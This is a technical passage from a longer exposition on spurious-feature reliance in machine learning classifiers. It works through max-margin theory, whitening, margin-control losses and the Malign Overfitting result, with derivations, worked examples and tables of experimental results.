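Adding this single hard minority example to the training set imposes the constraint $0.5\,w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{spu}}\ge1$. Together with the constraint from the majority example, this gives $w_{\text{core}}\ge2$, and the max-margin solution becomes $(2,0)$, which doesn't use the spurious feature at all. The original training set had one example from each group, so a difference in group size didn't cause the original classifier's reliance on the spurious feature.

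### The cheaper strategy in general

The same comparison works with many core features. Let the spurious feature be $+1$ or $-1$, and give it a weight of 1. This brings every majority example to a margin of 1 and every minority example to a margin of $-1$. The core features then have to add 2 to each minority margin, which takes the weights $2w_{\text{min}}$. The squared norm of this classifier is

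$$1+4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2,$$

compared with $\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2$ for the core-only classifier. In the two-point example, these are 2 and 4, and the max-margin classifier does better still with 1.

This construction works only if the weights that fit the minority don't reduce any majority example's margin. The full proof therefore uses the shortest core-only vector that also keeps the majority examples on the correct side. On the image data, its norm was about the same as $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$.

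Let $r=\|w_{\text{min}}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. In its informal version, Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem bounds the max-margin classifier's spurious weight by

$$1-2\sqrt r\ \le\ w_{\text{spu}}\ \le\ \frac1r-1.$$

The lower bound comes from the cheaper strategy. If the spurious weight is below 1, the core features still have to supply a margin of at least $1-w_{\text{spu}}$ on every example, which takes a norm of at least $(1-w_{\text{spu}})\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. The max-margin classifier's norm can't exceed that of the cheaper strategy, so

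$$w_{\text{spu}}\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{4r^2+\frac{1}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2}}.$$

When $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ is large, this is close to $1-2r$, which is a stronger bound than the informal one. By a similar argument, the weight is positive as long as fitting the minority takes less than about half the norm needed to fit the majority.

For the upper bound, a positive spurious weight lowers each minority margin by $w_{\text{spu}}$, so the core features must supply $1+w_{\text{spu}}$ on minority points, which requires a norm of at least $(1+w_{\text{spu}})\|w_{\text{min}}\|$. That norm can't exceed $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, because the core-only classifier is always available. In the two-point example, $r$ is 0.25, so the spurious weight must be between 0.29 and 3, and its actual value is 0.6.

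As the spurious correlation gets stronger, the minority group shrinks and $r$ approaches 0, which raises the spurious weight to about 1 or more. An example's margin then drops from 1 to about $-1$ if its background changes. When the two groups require similar norms, $r$ is close to 1 and the upper bound is close to 0. This dependence on $r$ matches the steady decline in accuracy on Binary-MNIST. But the theorem doesn't determine how many test examples the classifier will get wrong, because those with large core margins can still be classified correctly after their background changes.

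Nagarajan and colleagues suggested correcting this by multiplying the minority margins by a small constant before maximizing the smallest margin, which makes the minority artificially hard to fit. With a constant of $1/4$ in the two-point example, the minority constraint becomes $2w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{spu}}\ge4$ and the solution is $(2,0)$, with no spurious weight. The method requires group labels, and they warn in their slides that it may help only partially when there are many features.

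### The scale of the spurious feature

The size of the spurious feature also affects how much norm the classifier needs to use it. If the feature takes the values $\pm B$, a weight of $1/B$ is enough to bring the majority to a margin of 1, so a large $B$ requires little norm. If $B$ is very small, the required weight is so large that using the feature no longer reduces the total norm.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied this effect in linear classifiers trained on the features of an existing network. They rewrote the squared norm as

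$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The same amount of reliance costs less norm in a direction where the data vary more. Whitening, which removes correlations between the features and gives every direction the same variance, eliminates this advantage.

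Whitening a ResNet-50's features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and also helped on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a language task where negation words are the spurious attribute. As a possible reason, Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not correspond to high-variance directions.

Whitening doesn't remove geometric skew. In the two-point example, it leaves the solution at $(0.8,0.6)$. After whitening, the max-margin classifier minimizes the average squared margin while keeping every margin at least 1, and both margins in this example are already 1. The gain on Waterbirds is therefore evidence that feature scale matters there, but we can't use it to determine how much of the failure comes from hard examples missing from the minority.

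### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested ResNets on modified photographs. In one experiment, they drew colored lines on CIFAR-10 images, using a different color pattern for each class. Half of the training images had their own class's pattern, and the rest had one of the other nine. The network's accuracy was 84.6% on the training distribution and 72.5% on a test distribution where the correlation between pattern and class no longer held.

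In the second experiment, the color of the cat and dog photographs was unrelated to the label. About 20 of the 18,000 training photographs were greenish and the rest were bluish, while all the test photographs were greenish. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points, to about 58%. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training photographs were greenish.

They attribute the second result to a hidden spurious feature created by color. Each photograph appeared in both the blue and green channels, at 95% of its brightness in one and 5% in the other. Subtracting green from blue gives a normal picture for a bluish photograph and a negative for a greenish one. A cat detector applied to this difference would be right on the bluish majority and could be wrong on the greenish minority. But the network had only about 20 greenish photographs to learn from, so it may not have learned to use the green channel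 well. The accuracy drop alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The theorem doesn't cover either network, so it applies to them only by analogy. A deep network has no obvious equivalent of $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, so the researchers instead measured how far the weights moved from their initial values while fitting the data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, had already found that this distance grows at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$ for a five-layer network trained on $m$ MNIST images. At that rate, 100 times as many images would move the weights more than six times as far.

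The evidence from ResNets is mixed. On CIFAR-10, the distance grew with the size of the training set under stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, but levelled off under Adam with a decaying learning rate. Nagarajan and colleagues attributed the levelling off to the decay, which they said made it unfair to compare dataset sizes. But learning rate decay is common, so this is still a gap in the analogy.

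Another of their experiments suggests that geometric skew can't be the whole explanation for networks. They trained a ResNet on a version of CIFAR-10 in which every training image appeared once with each of the ten line patterns. This removed the differences in norm and group frequency, but the network was still somewhat sensitive to the lines. They suspected other causes specific to how networks learn.

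*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) states that how nonlinear models learn spurious features is still not understood, even for basic tasks, and then proves a result for one two-layer network.

### A linear test on real data

The Binary-MNIST experiment matches the theorem's linear model, but it doesn't fully separate geometric skew from memorization. With 50,000 random features and at most 6,400 images, a linear classifier could fit even random labels, so some of the growth in the norm may come from memorizing unusual digits.

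A smaller experiment on obesity data avoids this problem. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate people with lower levels of obesity from those with higher levels, using 20 features such as height, weight and habits. One feature recorded whether the person mainly used public transport, which had little relation to the label. A max-margin classifier trained on the original data gave this feature a weight of only 0.8% of its total norm and classified every test example correctly.

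They then selected a biased training set in which the transport feature agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The feature's weight rose to 12% of the norm. Test accuracy was 99.5% where the feature agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. The norm needed to fit the data without the transport feature also grew with the number of examples, as the theory requires. With 20 features and 591 training examples, the classifier had little capacity to memorize individual people.

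## Margin maximization without overparameterization, and the alternative of equal margins

The obesity experiment suggests that a preference for large margins can do harm even in a model too small to memorize much. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this preference in a linear task with more training examples than parameters. They concluded that training should not favour large margins when the core feature determines the label, and proposed training for equal margins instead.

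### A task with a perfect core feature

Each input in their task has $d$ coordinates:

$$x=(B\,a,\ y,\ \delta),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,I_{d-2}).$$

The core coordinate is the label $y$ itself. The attribute $a$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$ and $-y$ otherwise. Gradient descent learns the spurious coordinate faster than the core one because the factor $B > 1$ makes it larger. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random noise, useful only for memorizing.

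Without the noise, this would be the four-point dataset with a stretched background, and the max-margin classifier would ignore the background for any $B$.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with $d=300$, $B=10$ and $\rho=0.9$, then tested it with the correlation flipped, at $\rho=0.1$. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was around $10^{-9}$ and training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40%. The model classified about 90% of the majority test examples correctly and about 30% of the minority ones.

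At those rates, it would get only about 84% of new examples right even if the correlation stayed as it was in training. The spurious coordinate alone would give 90%, and the core coordinate 100%. Relying on the spurious feature lowers average accuracy here, unlike in Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, so a noisy core feature can't explain that reliance.

### Why noise can stand in for the core feature

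Suppose the training set has $k$ minority examples. As before, a spurious weight of $1/B$ brings the majority margins to 1 and the minority margins to $-1$. The proof then builds noise weights out of the minority examples themselves:

$$w_{\text{noise}}=\gamma\sum_{i\in\text{minority}} y_i\,\delta_i.$$

As in Sagawa and colleagues' linear model, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal. Before scaling by $\gamma$, a minority example's own noise vector adds about $d$ to its margin, while the other vectors together typically change it by about $\sqrt{kd}$. A majority example gets only the smaller change. Setting $\gamma=2/d$ therefore raises each minority margin by about 2 and shifts the majority margins by only about $2\sqrt{k/d}$. When $d$ is much larger than $k$, the classifier fits everything with a squared norm of roughly

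$$\frac{1}{B^2}+\frac{4k}{d}.$$

The theorem compares this with every classifier that relies on the core feature at least as much as on the spurious one, meaning $w_{\text{core}}\ge B\,w_{\text{spu}}$. If such a classifier has a small core weight, its spurious contribution is small too. Noise then has to supply most of the margin on the majority examples as well, which far outnumber the minority examples.

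The theorem says that for large enough $n$, with $k<n/10$,

$$d\ge C_1\,k\log(3n)\quad\text{and}\quad B>C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

the max-margin classifier has $B\,w_{\text{spu}}>w_{\text{core}}$ with probability at least $1-1/(3n)$. The margin of a new minority example is then centred on a negative number, so accuracy on the minority is below 50%. Geometric skew guarantees only a positive spurious weight, which need not cause any errors. In one of Puli and colleagues' own runs, with 200 dimensions, the model had a positive spurious weight and still reached 100% test accuracy.

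The required dimension depends mainly on the size of the minority rather than the size of the whole training set. So if $d=\tau n$ for some $\tau$ below 1, the result still holds as long as $k$ is less than both $n/10$ and $\tau n/(C_1\log 3n)$, even though the model then has fewer parameters than training examples.

### How many dimensions the effect needs

The constant $C_1$ in the proof is more than five million. For the theorem to cover the experiment, the data would need about 4.5 billion dimensions instead of 300. Even with a single minority example, the corollary requires over 100 million training examples.

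Loose constants are common in proofs like this, and the effect could easily appear much sooner. But there is a more direct way to check what the max-margin classifier does in the experiment. The core coordinate adds the same amount, $w_{\text{core}}$, to every margin, so the other coordinates have to supply at least $1-w_{\text{core}}$ on every example. Let $Q$ be the smallest squared norm with which they could give every example a margin of 1 on their own. The total squared norm is then

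$$w_{\text{core}}^2+(1-w_{\text{core}})^2\,Q,$$

which is smallest at $w_{\text{core}}=Q/(1+Q)$. If $Q$ is large, the classifier uses almost nothing but the core feature. If the other coordinates can't separate the data at all, it uses only the core feature.

For 1,000 examples with a 10% minority, a standard calculation for Gaussian data suggests that the other coordinates need around 260 dimensions to separate the data. At 300 dimensions, $Q$ is still about 90, and the true max-margin classifier would get about 99% of its margin from the core feature and classify nearly every test example correctly.

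Unfinished training therefore probably explains the poor test accuracy. Gradient descent turns toward the max-margin direction so slowly that it may not have reached it even at a loss of $10^{-9}$. The large value of $B$ also makes the model learn the spurious feature faster early in training.

The max-margin classifier does fail in this task with more dimensions: by the same calculation, the spurious feature starts to outweigh the core feature somewhere between 700 and 800. That is still fewer than the 1,000 examples, so the paper's main conclusion holds. But the failure requires a model with enough parameters to fit the training data without the core feature, and we can't tell whether a model has enough just by comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples.

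### Equal margins

A classifier that uses only the core coordinate gives every example the same margin. Relying on the spurious coordinate raises the majority margins and lowers the minority ones. The max-margin criterion allows this as long as no margin falls below 1.

Puli and colleagues proved that when $d<n$, any linear classifier with the same positive margin $b$ on every training example must use the core feature alone. Equal margins mean that

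$$w_{\text{core}}+B\,w_{\text{spu}}\,a_iy_i+w_{\text{noise}}\cdot(y_i\delta_i)=b$$

for all $n$ examples. These are $n$ equations in only $d$ unknowns. Setting $w_{\text{core}}=b$ and everything else to zero solves them. Because the noise is random, there is no other solution, provided that both groups appear in the training set. One minority example is enough.

The logistic loss never pushes large margins back down. *Margin-control* losses fall until the margin reaches a target and then rise. The simplest one adds a penalty on the size of the output:

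$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-y f(x)}\big)+\lambda f(x)^2.$$

This is an earlier method called *spectral decoupling*, which its inventors justified differently. Another version computes the logistic loss on a damped margin, $m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))$, where $m$ is the true margin, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $T$ sets the target. This loss is lowest when $m$ is about $1.28\,T$. Of the other two versions, one penalizes the logarithm of $1+f(x)^2$, and the other treats a margin above the target as if it fell short by the same amount.

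On the 300-dimensional task, margin control brought test accuracy to 100% or nearly 100% within 5,000 passes. It did the same for a two-layer network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples with 100 dimensions, where ordinary training stayed below 40%. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit the explanation that ordinary training was unfinished, because with a finite target the weights can settle instead of growing forever.

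### Results on photographs and online comments

Puli and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious attribute is the mention of certain demographic identities. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with the range over the four margin-control losses. "Tuned with group labels" means they chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Otherwise they chose them by accuracy averaged over the classes.

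| Dataset | ERM, tuned with group labels | Margin control, tuned with group labels | ERM, tuned without | Margin control, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every margin-control loss beat ERM on every dataset under both kinds of tuning. However, each average comes from only two runs, and ERM's accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

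Whether equal margins caused the gains is less clear. More than 75% of the examples in each dataset belong to one class, so the researchers gave the two classes different targets or scales in the margin-control losses. The ERM baseline had no such adjustment, so some of the improvement may come from handling the class imbalance. The uniqueness proof also doesn't apply, because these networks have more parameters than examples. Many equal-margin solutions exist, including some that use the spurious feature. In all of these runs, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped determine which one training reached.

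ERM's sensitivity to its settings is better evidence. On CelebA, ERM exceeded 60% worst-group accuracy with only two of the eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The best model used a large learning rate and had a training loss of about 0.4 on both the majority and the minority. With a smaller rate, the minority had a higher loss, and worst-group accuracy was 20 points lower. Training that happened to keep the margins similar also did better on the worst group, as the theory predicts.

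### How much depends on feature scale

The squared norm $1/B^2+4k/d$ shows how $B$ affects the theoretical result. Suppose $d$ is large enough to make the second term negligible but still well below $n$, so that noise can't fit the majority. Then $Q$ is about $1/B^2$, and the spurious feature supplies $1/(1+Q)$ of the majority margin, which is 99% at $B=10$, 80% at $B=2$ and 50% at $B=1$. The classifier gets most new minority examples wrong only if the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core feature.

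Whitening removes this advantage. Holstege and colleagues proved that in Puli and colleagues' task, with $d<n$, the max-margin classifier on whitened data uses only the core feature, whatever the value of $B$. After whitening, the ideal solution gives every example a margin of exactly 1, and the core feature alone can achieve this. They also simulated a slightly noisy core feature and a spurious feature with five times its scale. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and much better accuracy than ordinary training when there were more. When the two numbers are nearly equal, plain whitening can magnify the noise and lead to poor accuracy, so they used a corrected estimate of the variances.

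On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 23.6 points higher with whitening than with *standardization*, which gives each coordinate the same variance without removing correlations between coordinates. Standardization was about 10 points worse than leaving the features unprocessed. Whitening may have been needed because a background that affects many correlated coordinates can still produce a direction of high variance after each coordinate is rescaled, though the experiment didn't trace those directions to the background.

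Whitening and margin control are closely related. For a linear model on centred data, Holstege and colleagues showed that spectral decoupling is the same as logistic regression on whitened data with a penalty on the squared norm. Both methods have the same weakness when the core feature is noisy. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proved that as the spectral decoupling penalty grows, a linear model's decision boundary approaches that of least squares, which uses any feature that helps predict the label, including a spurious one.

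In Holstege and colleagues' formulas for whitened data with more noise dimensions than examples, the weights depend strongly on the noise in the core and spurious features. With a 90% correlation and equal noise in both features, measured on the same scale, a noise variance of 0.01 gives a core weight of 0.97 and a spurious weight of 0.02. A variance of 1 gives weights of 0.40 and 0.24. These numbers support Lim and colleagues' conclusion that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of reliance on spurious features.

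In nonlinear networks, scale is only part of what makes a feature easy to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports experiments in which a spurious feature was much more "available" to the network than the core feature but predicted the label less well. Networks could still rely on the spurious feature more than the core one, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

Removing the preference for easy features may not always help. Muon, a fast optimizer that many researchers have recently adopted, lacks gradient descent's tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found that losing this tendency may make a model more prone to fitting spurious features. Whitening helps when the high-variance feature is spurious, but it could do harm when that feature is the core one.

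## Whether any classifier that fits all its training data can avoid the spurious feature

Margin control and whitening change which interpolating classifier a model learns, but they would help little if every interpolating classifier the model could learn relied on the spurious feature. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that this can happen in a simple linear problem. Their theorem covers every linear classifier that separates the training data by at least a chosen margin, not just the max-margin one.

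### Two training environments

The training data come from two environments, which differ in how closely the spurious feature follows the label. The labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common, and each input is

$$x=y\,\mu_c+\theta\,y\,\mu_s+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I_d).$$

The core feature is a vector $\mu_c$ of length $r_c$, and the spurious feature is an orthogonal vector $\mu_s$ of length $r_s$. The spurious feature agrees with the label when $\theta=1$, is absent when $\theta=0$, and is reversed when $\theta=-1$. The training set has $N_1$ examples from a first environment, where $\theta_1=1$, and $N_2$ examples from a second, where $\theta_2$ has some other value. If the first environment were birds on their usual backgrounds, a second environment with $\theta_2=0$ would be birds photographed against a blank wall.

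The *robust error* of a classifier is its highest error over all values of $\theta$ from $-1$ to 1, including values that never occur in training. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, this is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu_c-|w\cdot\mu_s|}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

which is at least 1/2 exactly when $|w\cdot\mu_s|\ge w\cdot\mu_c$.

The *normalized margin* is the smallest value of $y_i(w\cdot x_i)$ in the training set, divided by $\|w\|\sigma\sqrt d$. Dividing by $\sigma\sqrt d$, which is roughly the length of an input, makes margins comparable across dimensions.

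### The theorem

Take any reasonably large sample sizes, any target error $\varepsilon$ above zero, and any normalized margin $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$, where $N=N_1+N_2$. The theorem says that there are values of $d$, $\sigma$, $r_c$ and $r_s$ for which all of the following hold with high probability:

- An algorithm can learn a classifier with robust error below $\varepsilon$ from the training data.
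- The data can be interpolated. The average of the vectors $y_ix_i$ separates them with a normalized margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
- Any classifier learned from the data that separates them with a normalized margin of at least $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

For the last part, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point in random directions, and the learner must estimate them from the training data alone. The theorem also requires $\theta_2>-N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$, so the spurious correlation in the second environment can be weaker or absent but usually not strongly reversed.

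### Why a margin brings in the spurious feature

Any weight vector can be written as a combination of the training inputs plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them:

$$w=\sum_i\beta_i\,y_ix_i+w_\perp.$$

The analysis can focus on the coefficients $\beta_i$, because the remainder has no effect on the training margins and almost none on $w\cdot\mu_c$ or $w\cdot\mu_s$. The data are the only source of information about $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$, and in high dimensions a remainder chosen without that information is nearly orthogonal to both.

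The inputs are nearly orthogonal to each other too, so the margin of example $i$ is about $\beta_i\sigma^2d$. A normalized margin of $\gamma$ therefore requires every $\beta_i$ to be at least about $\gamma\|\beta\|$, where $\|\beta\|$ is the length of the list of coefficients. But each input contains a copy of the spurious feature as well as the core one. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the sums of the coefficients in the two environments, then

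$$w\cdot\mu_c\approx r_c^2\,(B_1+B_2),\qquad w\cdot\mu_s\approx r_s^2\,(B_1+\theta_2B_2).$$

With $\theta_2=0$, the spurious term is $r_s^2B_1$, and the margin requirement keeps $B_1$ at or above $N_1\gamma\|\beta\|$. Since $B_2$ is at most $\sqrt{N_2}\,\|\beta\|$, the spurious term outweighs the core term whenever

$$\frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2}\ \ge\ 1+\frac{\sqrt{N_2}}{N_1\gamma}.$$

This is an approximate version of the argument, without the constants in the full proof.

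In Sagawa and colleagues' linear model, the noise features used for memorization contained no information about the background. Here the learner cannot separate an example's noise from its spurious feature, so memorizing 800 examples adds 800 small copies of $\mu_s$ to the weights, and these accumulate.

### A robust interpolator that the data don't reveal

For example, let $N_1=800$, $N_2=100$, $\theta_2=0$, $\sigma=1$, $d=10^8$, $r_c^2=3{,}000$ and $r_s^2=12{,}000$. The formulas above give approximate results for four classifiers, each a weighted sum of the vectors $y_ix_i$:

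| Examples used | Normalized margin | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| All 900, weighted equally | 0.032 | 100% |
| All 900, with those from the second environment weighted 50 times as heavily | 0.002 | 6% |
| Only the 100 from the second environment | Misclassifies about one training example | 0.1% |
| All 900, weighted equally, after removing $\mu_s$ from every input | 0.033 | Near 0% |

The last row shows that a robust interpolator with a large margin exists, as Wald and colleagues also point out, but constructing it requires knowing $\mu_s$. The natural estimate of $\mu_s$ is the difference between the two environments' averages of $y_ix_i$. In this example, the noise in that estimate is nearly ten times as long as $\mu_s$, so removing the estimated direction would eliminate only about 1% of the classifier's spurious component.

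The theorem doesn't rule out the classifier in the second row, because its margin is small. That classifier fits all its training data, can be learned from the data, and has a robust error of only 6%. By the approximate condition above, a learned classifier is sure to fail in this example only if its normalized margin is above about 0.004.

The paper's abstract says the result covers interpolation with an arbitrarily small margin. The theorem does hold for any margin $\gamma$, but its dimension and signal strengths depend on $\gamma$, and a smaller margin requires a relatively stronger spurious feature. For a fixed problem, a learner may be able to interpolate and stay robust by accepting a smaller margin. In the third row, for instance, memorizing the one misclassified example would barely change the robust error.

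### An algorithm that doesn't interpolate

The algorithm in the first part of the theorem sets aside some of the data from each environment. It first trains a separate classifier on each environment's remaining data, which gives weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. It then uses the held-out data to choose two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and returns $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$. It looks for a combination that classifies well and treats positive examples alike in both environments, a fairness condition known as *equal opportunity*.

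This condition prevents the classifier from using the spurious feature. The average output on new positive examples is $w\cdot\mu_c+\theta\,w\cdot\mu_s$, so the averages in two environments with different values of $\theta$ can match only if $w\cdot\mu_s=0$. In the example with 900 points, the algorithm would give $w_1$ almost no weight and rely on $w_2$.

The second stage needs held-out data because, on the examples used to train $w_1$ and $w_2$, memorized noise would dominate the outputs and hide the effect of the spurious feature. The second stage can't memorize the held-out examples because it has only two numbers to adjust.

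Wald and colleagues simulated the problem with 800 and 100 examples, $\theta_1=1$, $\theta_2=0$, $r_c=1$ and $r_s=2$, and repeated each run with 15 random seeds. They compared their two-stage algorithm with ERM and with several methods meant to make a classifier behave the same way in every environment. One of these, invariant risk minimization (IRM), penalizes a model if adjusting its output separately for each environment would lower the loss. The invariance methods were more robust than ERM in low dimensions, but their advantage shrank as the dimension grew and they began to interpolate. The two-stage algorithm stayed robust and did not interpolate.

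Once a model fits all its training data, its training error is zero in both environments, so a penalty on differences between them has little left to penalize. Wald and colleagues' analysis also suggests that the usual IRM penalty pushes an interpolating model toward the max-margin classifier, the kind of solution the theorem rules out.

The Waterbirds experiment used the same kind of random features as Sagawa and colleagues, and its models began to interpolate at about 1,000 features. Over 25 runs, the two-stage algorithm reduced the gap between groups in the false-negative rate (the share of positive examples that a classifier misses) by 20% on average. It reduced the gap at every model size, including sizes too small to interpolate, so the experiment supports the algorithm but is weak evidence that interpolation caused the gap.

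### When the minority has the opposite correlation

A few months before *Malign Overfitting*, Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*. They studied similar Gaussian data, but with the spurious feature reversed in the minority group ($\theta_2=-1$). They proved that an interpolating classifier can achieve worst-group error approaching zero as the dimension grows, however small the minority's share of the data.

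Their method uses the *vector-scaling loss*, which multiplies each margin by a factor $\Delta_g$ inside the loss:

$$\omega_g\log\!\big(1+e^{-\Delta_g\,y f(x)+\iota_g}\big).$$

Here $\omega_g$ and $\iota_g$ are further adjustments for group $g$. Setting $\Delta_g$ close to the group's share of the training set makes training give minority examples proportionally larger margins. (Ordinary reweighting changes only $\omega_g$, which doesn't have this effect in the long run.)

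The formula for $w\cdot\mu_s$ shows why this works. With $\theta_2=-1$, the spurious term is $r_s^2(B_1-B_2)$. The adjusted loss makes each coefficient inversely proportional to the size of its group, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ are about equal and the spurious contributions cancel. With 800 majority and 100 minority examples, each minority example gets eight times the weight of a majority one. The normalized margin is then about 0.012, roughly a third of the largest possible. Behnia and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the core feature is at least as strong as the spurious one, whereas the theorem in *Malign Overfitting* relies on the spurious feature being stronger.

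This cancellation is impossible when $\theta_2$ is zero or positive, because every coefficient has to be positive, which is why Wald and colleagues' theorem has a condition on $\theta_2$. For the theorem to cover a fully reversed second environment at a margin of $1/(4\sqrt N)$, the first environment would need about 4,600 times as many examples as the second. In Waterbirds, where the minority backgrounds are reversed, the majority groups are only 19 times as large as the minority groups. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a robust interpolator for data with Waterbirds' proportions, even in the linear model.

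*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) describes another way to make group weights matter after interpolation, using a loss whose tail shrinks polynomially instead of exponentially. Wald and colleagues present their theorem as a fundamental obstacle to such attempts. That description is fair when the second environment lacks the spurious correlation, but much less fair when the second environment reverses it.

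Adjusting the margins has a drawback, which Lai and Muthukumar (2024) analyzed in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*. They proved upper and lower bounds on each group's error that match up to constants. One of their simulations has 100,000 dimensions and 200 examples, 10 of them in the minority, with equally strong core and spurious features. The table gives the order of magnitude that, according to their formulas with $\sigma=1$, $(r_c^2+r_s^2)^2$ must reach for a group's error to approach zero.

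| Training | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 500 | 200,000 |
| Margins adjusted by group size | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The adjustment makes the minority much easier to classify and the majority harder, so it can lower average accuracy. A penalty on the squared norm changes only the constants. Lai and Muthukumar leave open whether a method that doesn't favour a small Euclidean norm could avoid this trade-off.

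### Larger models and pretrained networks

Other theoretical work finds that extra parameters can make an interpolating model more robust. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied regression on random features when the test inputs are shifted but their relation to the output stays the same. The smallest-norm interpolating model had a substantial error on the shifted inputs, and adding more random features reduced that error. Memorized noise causes the extra error, and it interferes less with new predictions when there are more random features. The shift is independent of the original input, so this setting has no spurious feature that agrees with the label in training and then reverses.

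von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) considered small changes to the input in *The Price of Robustness*. They measured how far inputs lie from the decision boundary on average, and assumed that no classifier in the model family is perfectly accurate. If a model has about as many parameters as training examples and fits them all, then its decision boundary must pass close to typical inputs. Keeping the boundary further away can take on the order of $nd$ parameters, for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. But swapping a forest for a lake is a large change to a photograph, so a classifier can be stable in this sense and still depend on the background.

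Neither result conflicts with *Malign Overfitting*, which doesn't prove that making a model larger makes it less robust. In that paper, $d$ is the dimension of the data, so raising $d$ adds more noise to every example, whereas widening a network doesn't change the data.

The theorem also assumes that the learner has no prior information about where the core and spurious features lie. A pretrained network has already learned from many other images, and its features may make a bird's shape easy to distinguish from its background. A robust interpolator that can't be found from 900 examples alone might be easy to find with those features.

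## How gradient descent keeps a spurious correlation it absorbed early

The explanations so far mostly concern the classifier that training would reach if it ran forever. On some datasets that classifier ignores the spurious feature, but a real training run stops long before reaching it. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier still relies on the spurious feature when training stops partway, and more so when the majority group is larger. They call the cause *statistical skew*, because it depends on how often each group appears in the training set and not on how hard its examples are.

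### The first step

Training usually starts with weights at or near zero. Every example then has a margin near zero and about the same influence on the gradient, so the first step moves the weights toward the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training set. In the four-point dataset, the core feature always equals the label, and its average is 1. The spurious feature agrees with the label on a share $p$ of the examples and disagrees on the rest, so its average is

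$$p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

With a 90% majority, the spurious weight is 80% as large as the core weight after one step of gradient descent, even though the max-margin classifier for this dataset gives the background no weight. With balanced groups, the spurious weight is still zero after that step.

If the spurious feature takes the values $\pm B$, the step adds $(2p-1)B$ to its weight, and multiplying by the feature contributes another factor of $B$. Minority margins therefore change in proportion to $1-(2p-1)B^2$. For $p=0.9$, this change is negative once $B$ exceeds about 1.12, so training starts by making the classifier worse on the minority.

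### The four-point dataset solved exactly

Later steps are easy to follow if we use the exponential loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, and treat training as a continuous process that starts from zero weights. For $B=1$, the loss is

$$p\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{spu}})}+(1-p)\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{spu}})}.$$

The two exponents contain the majority margin, $w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{spu}}$, and the minority margin, $w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{spu}}$. The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, so raising one margin leaves the other unchanged. The majority margin grows at the rate $2p\,e^{-\text{margin}}$ and the minority margin at the rate $2(1-p)\,e^{-\text{margin}}$, which gives margins of $\ln(1+2pt)$ and $\ln(1+2(1-p)t)$ at time $t$. The weights are half the sum and half the difference:

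$$w_{\text{core}}=\tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt)+\ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big],$$

$$w_{\text{spu}}=\tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt)-\ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big].$$

For $p=0.9$, the weights develop as follows:

| Time $t$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
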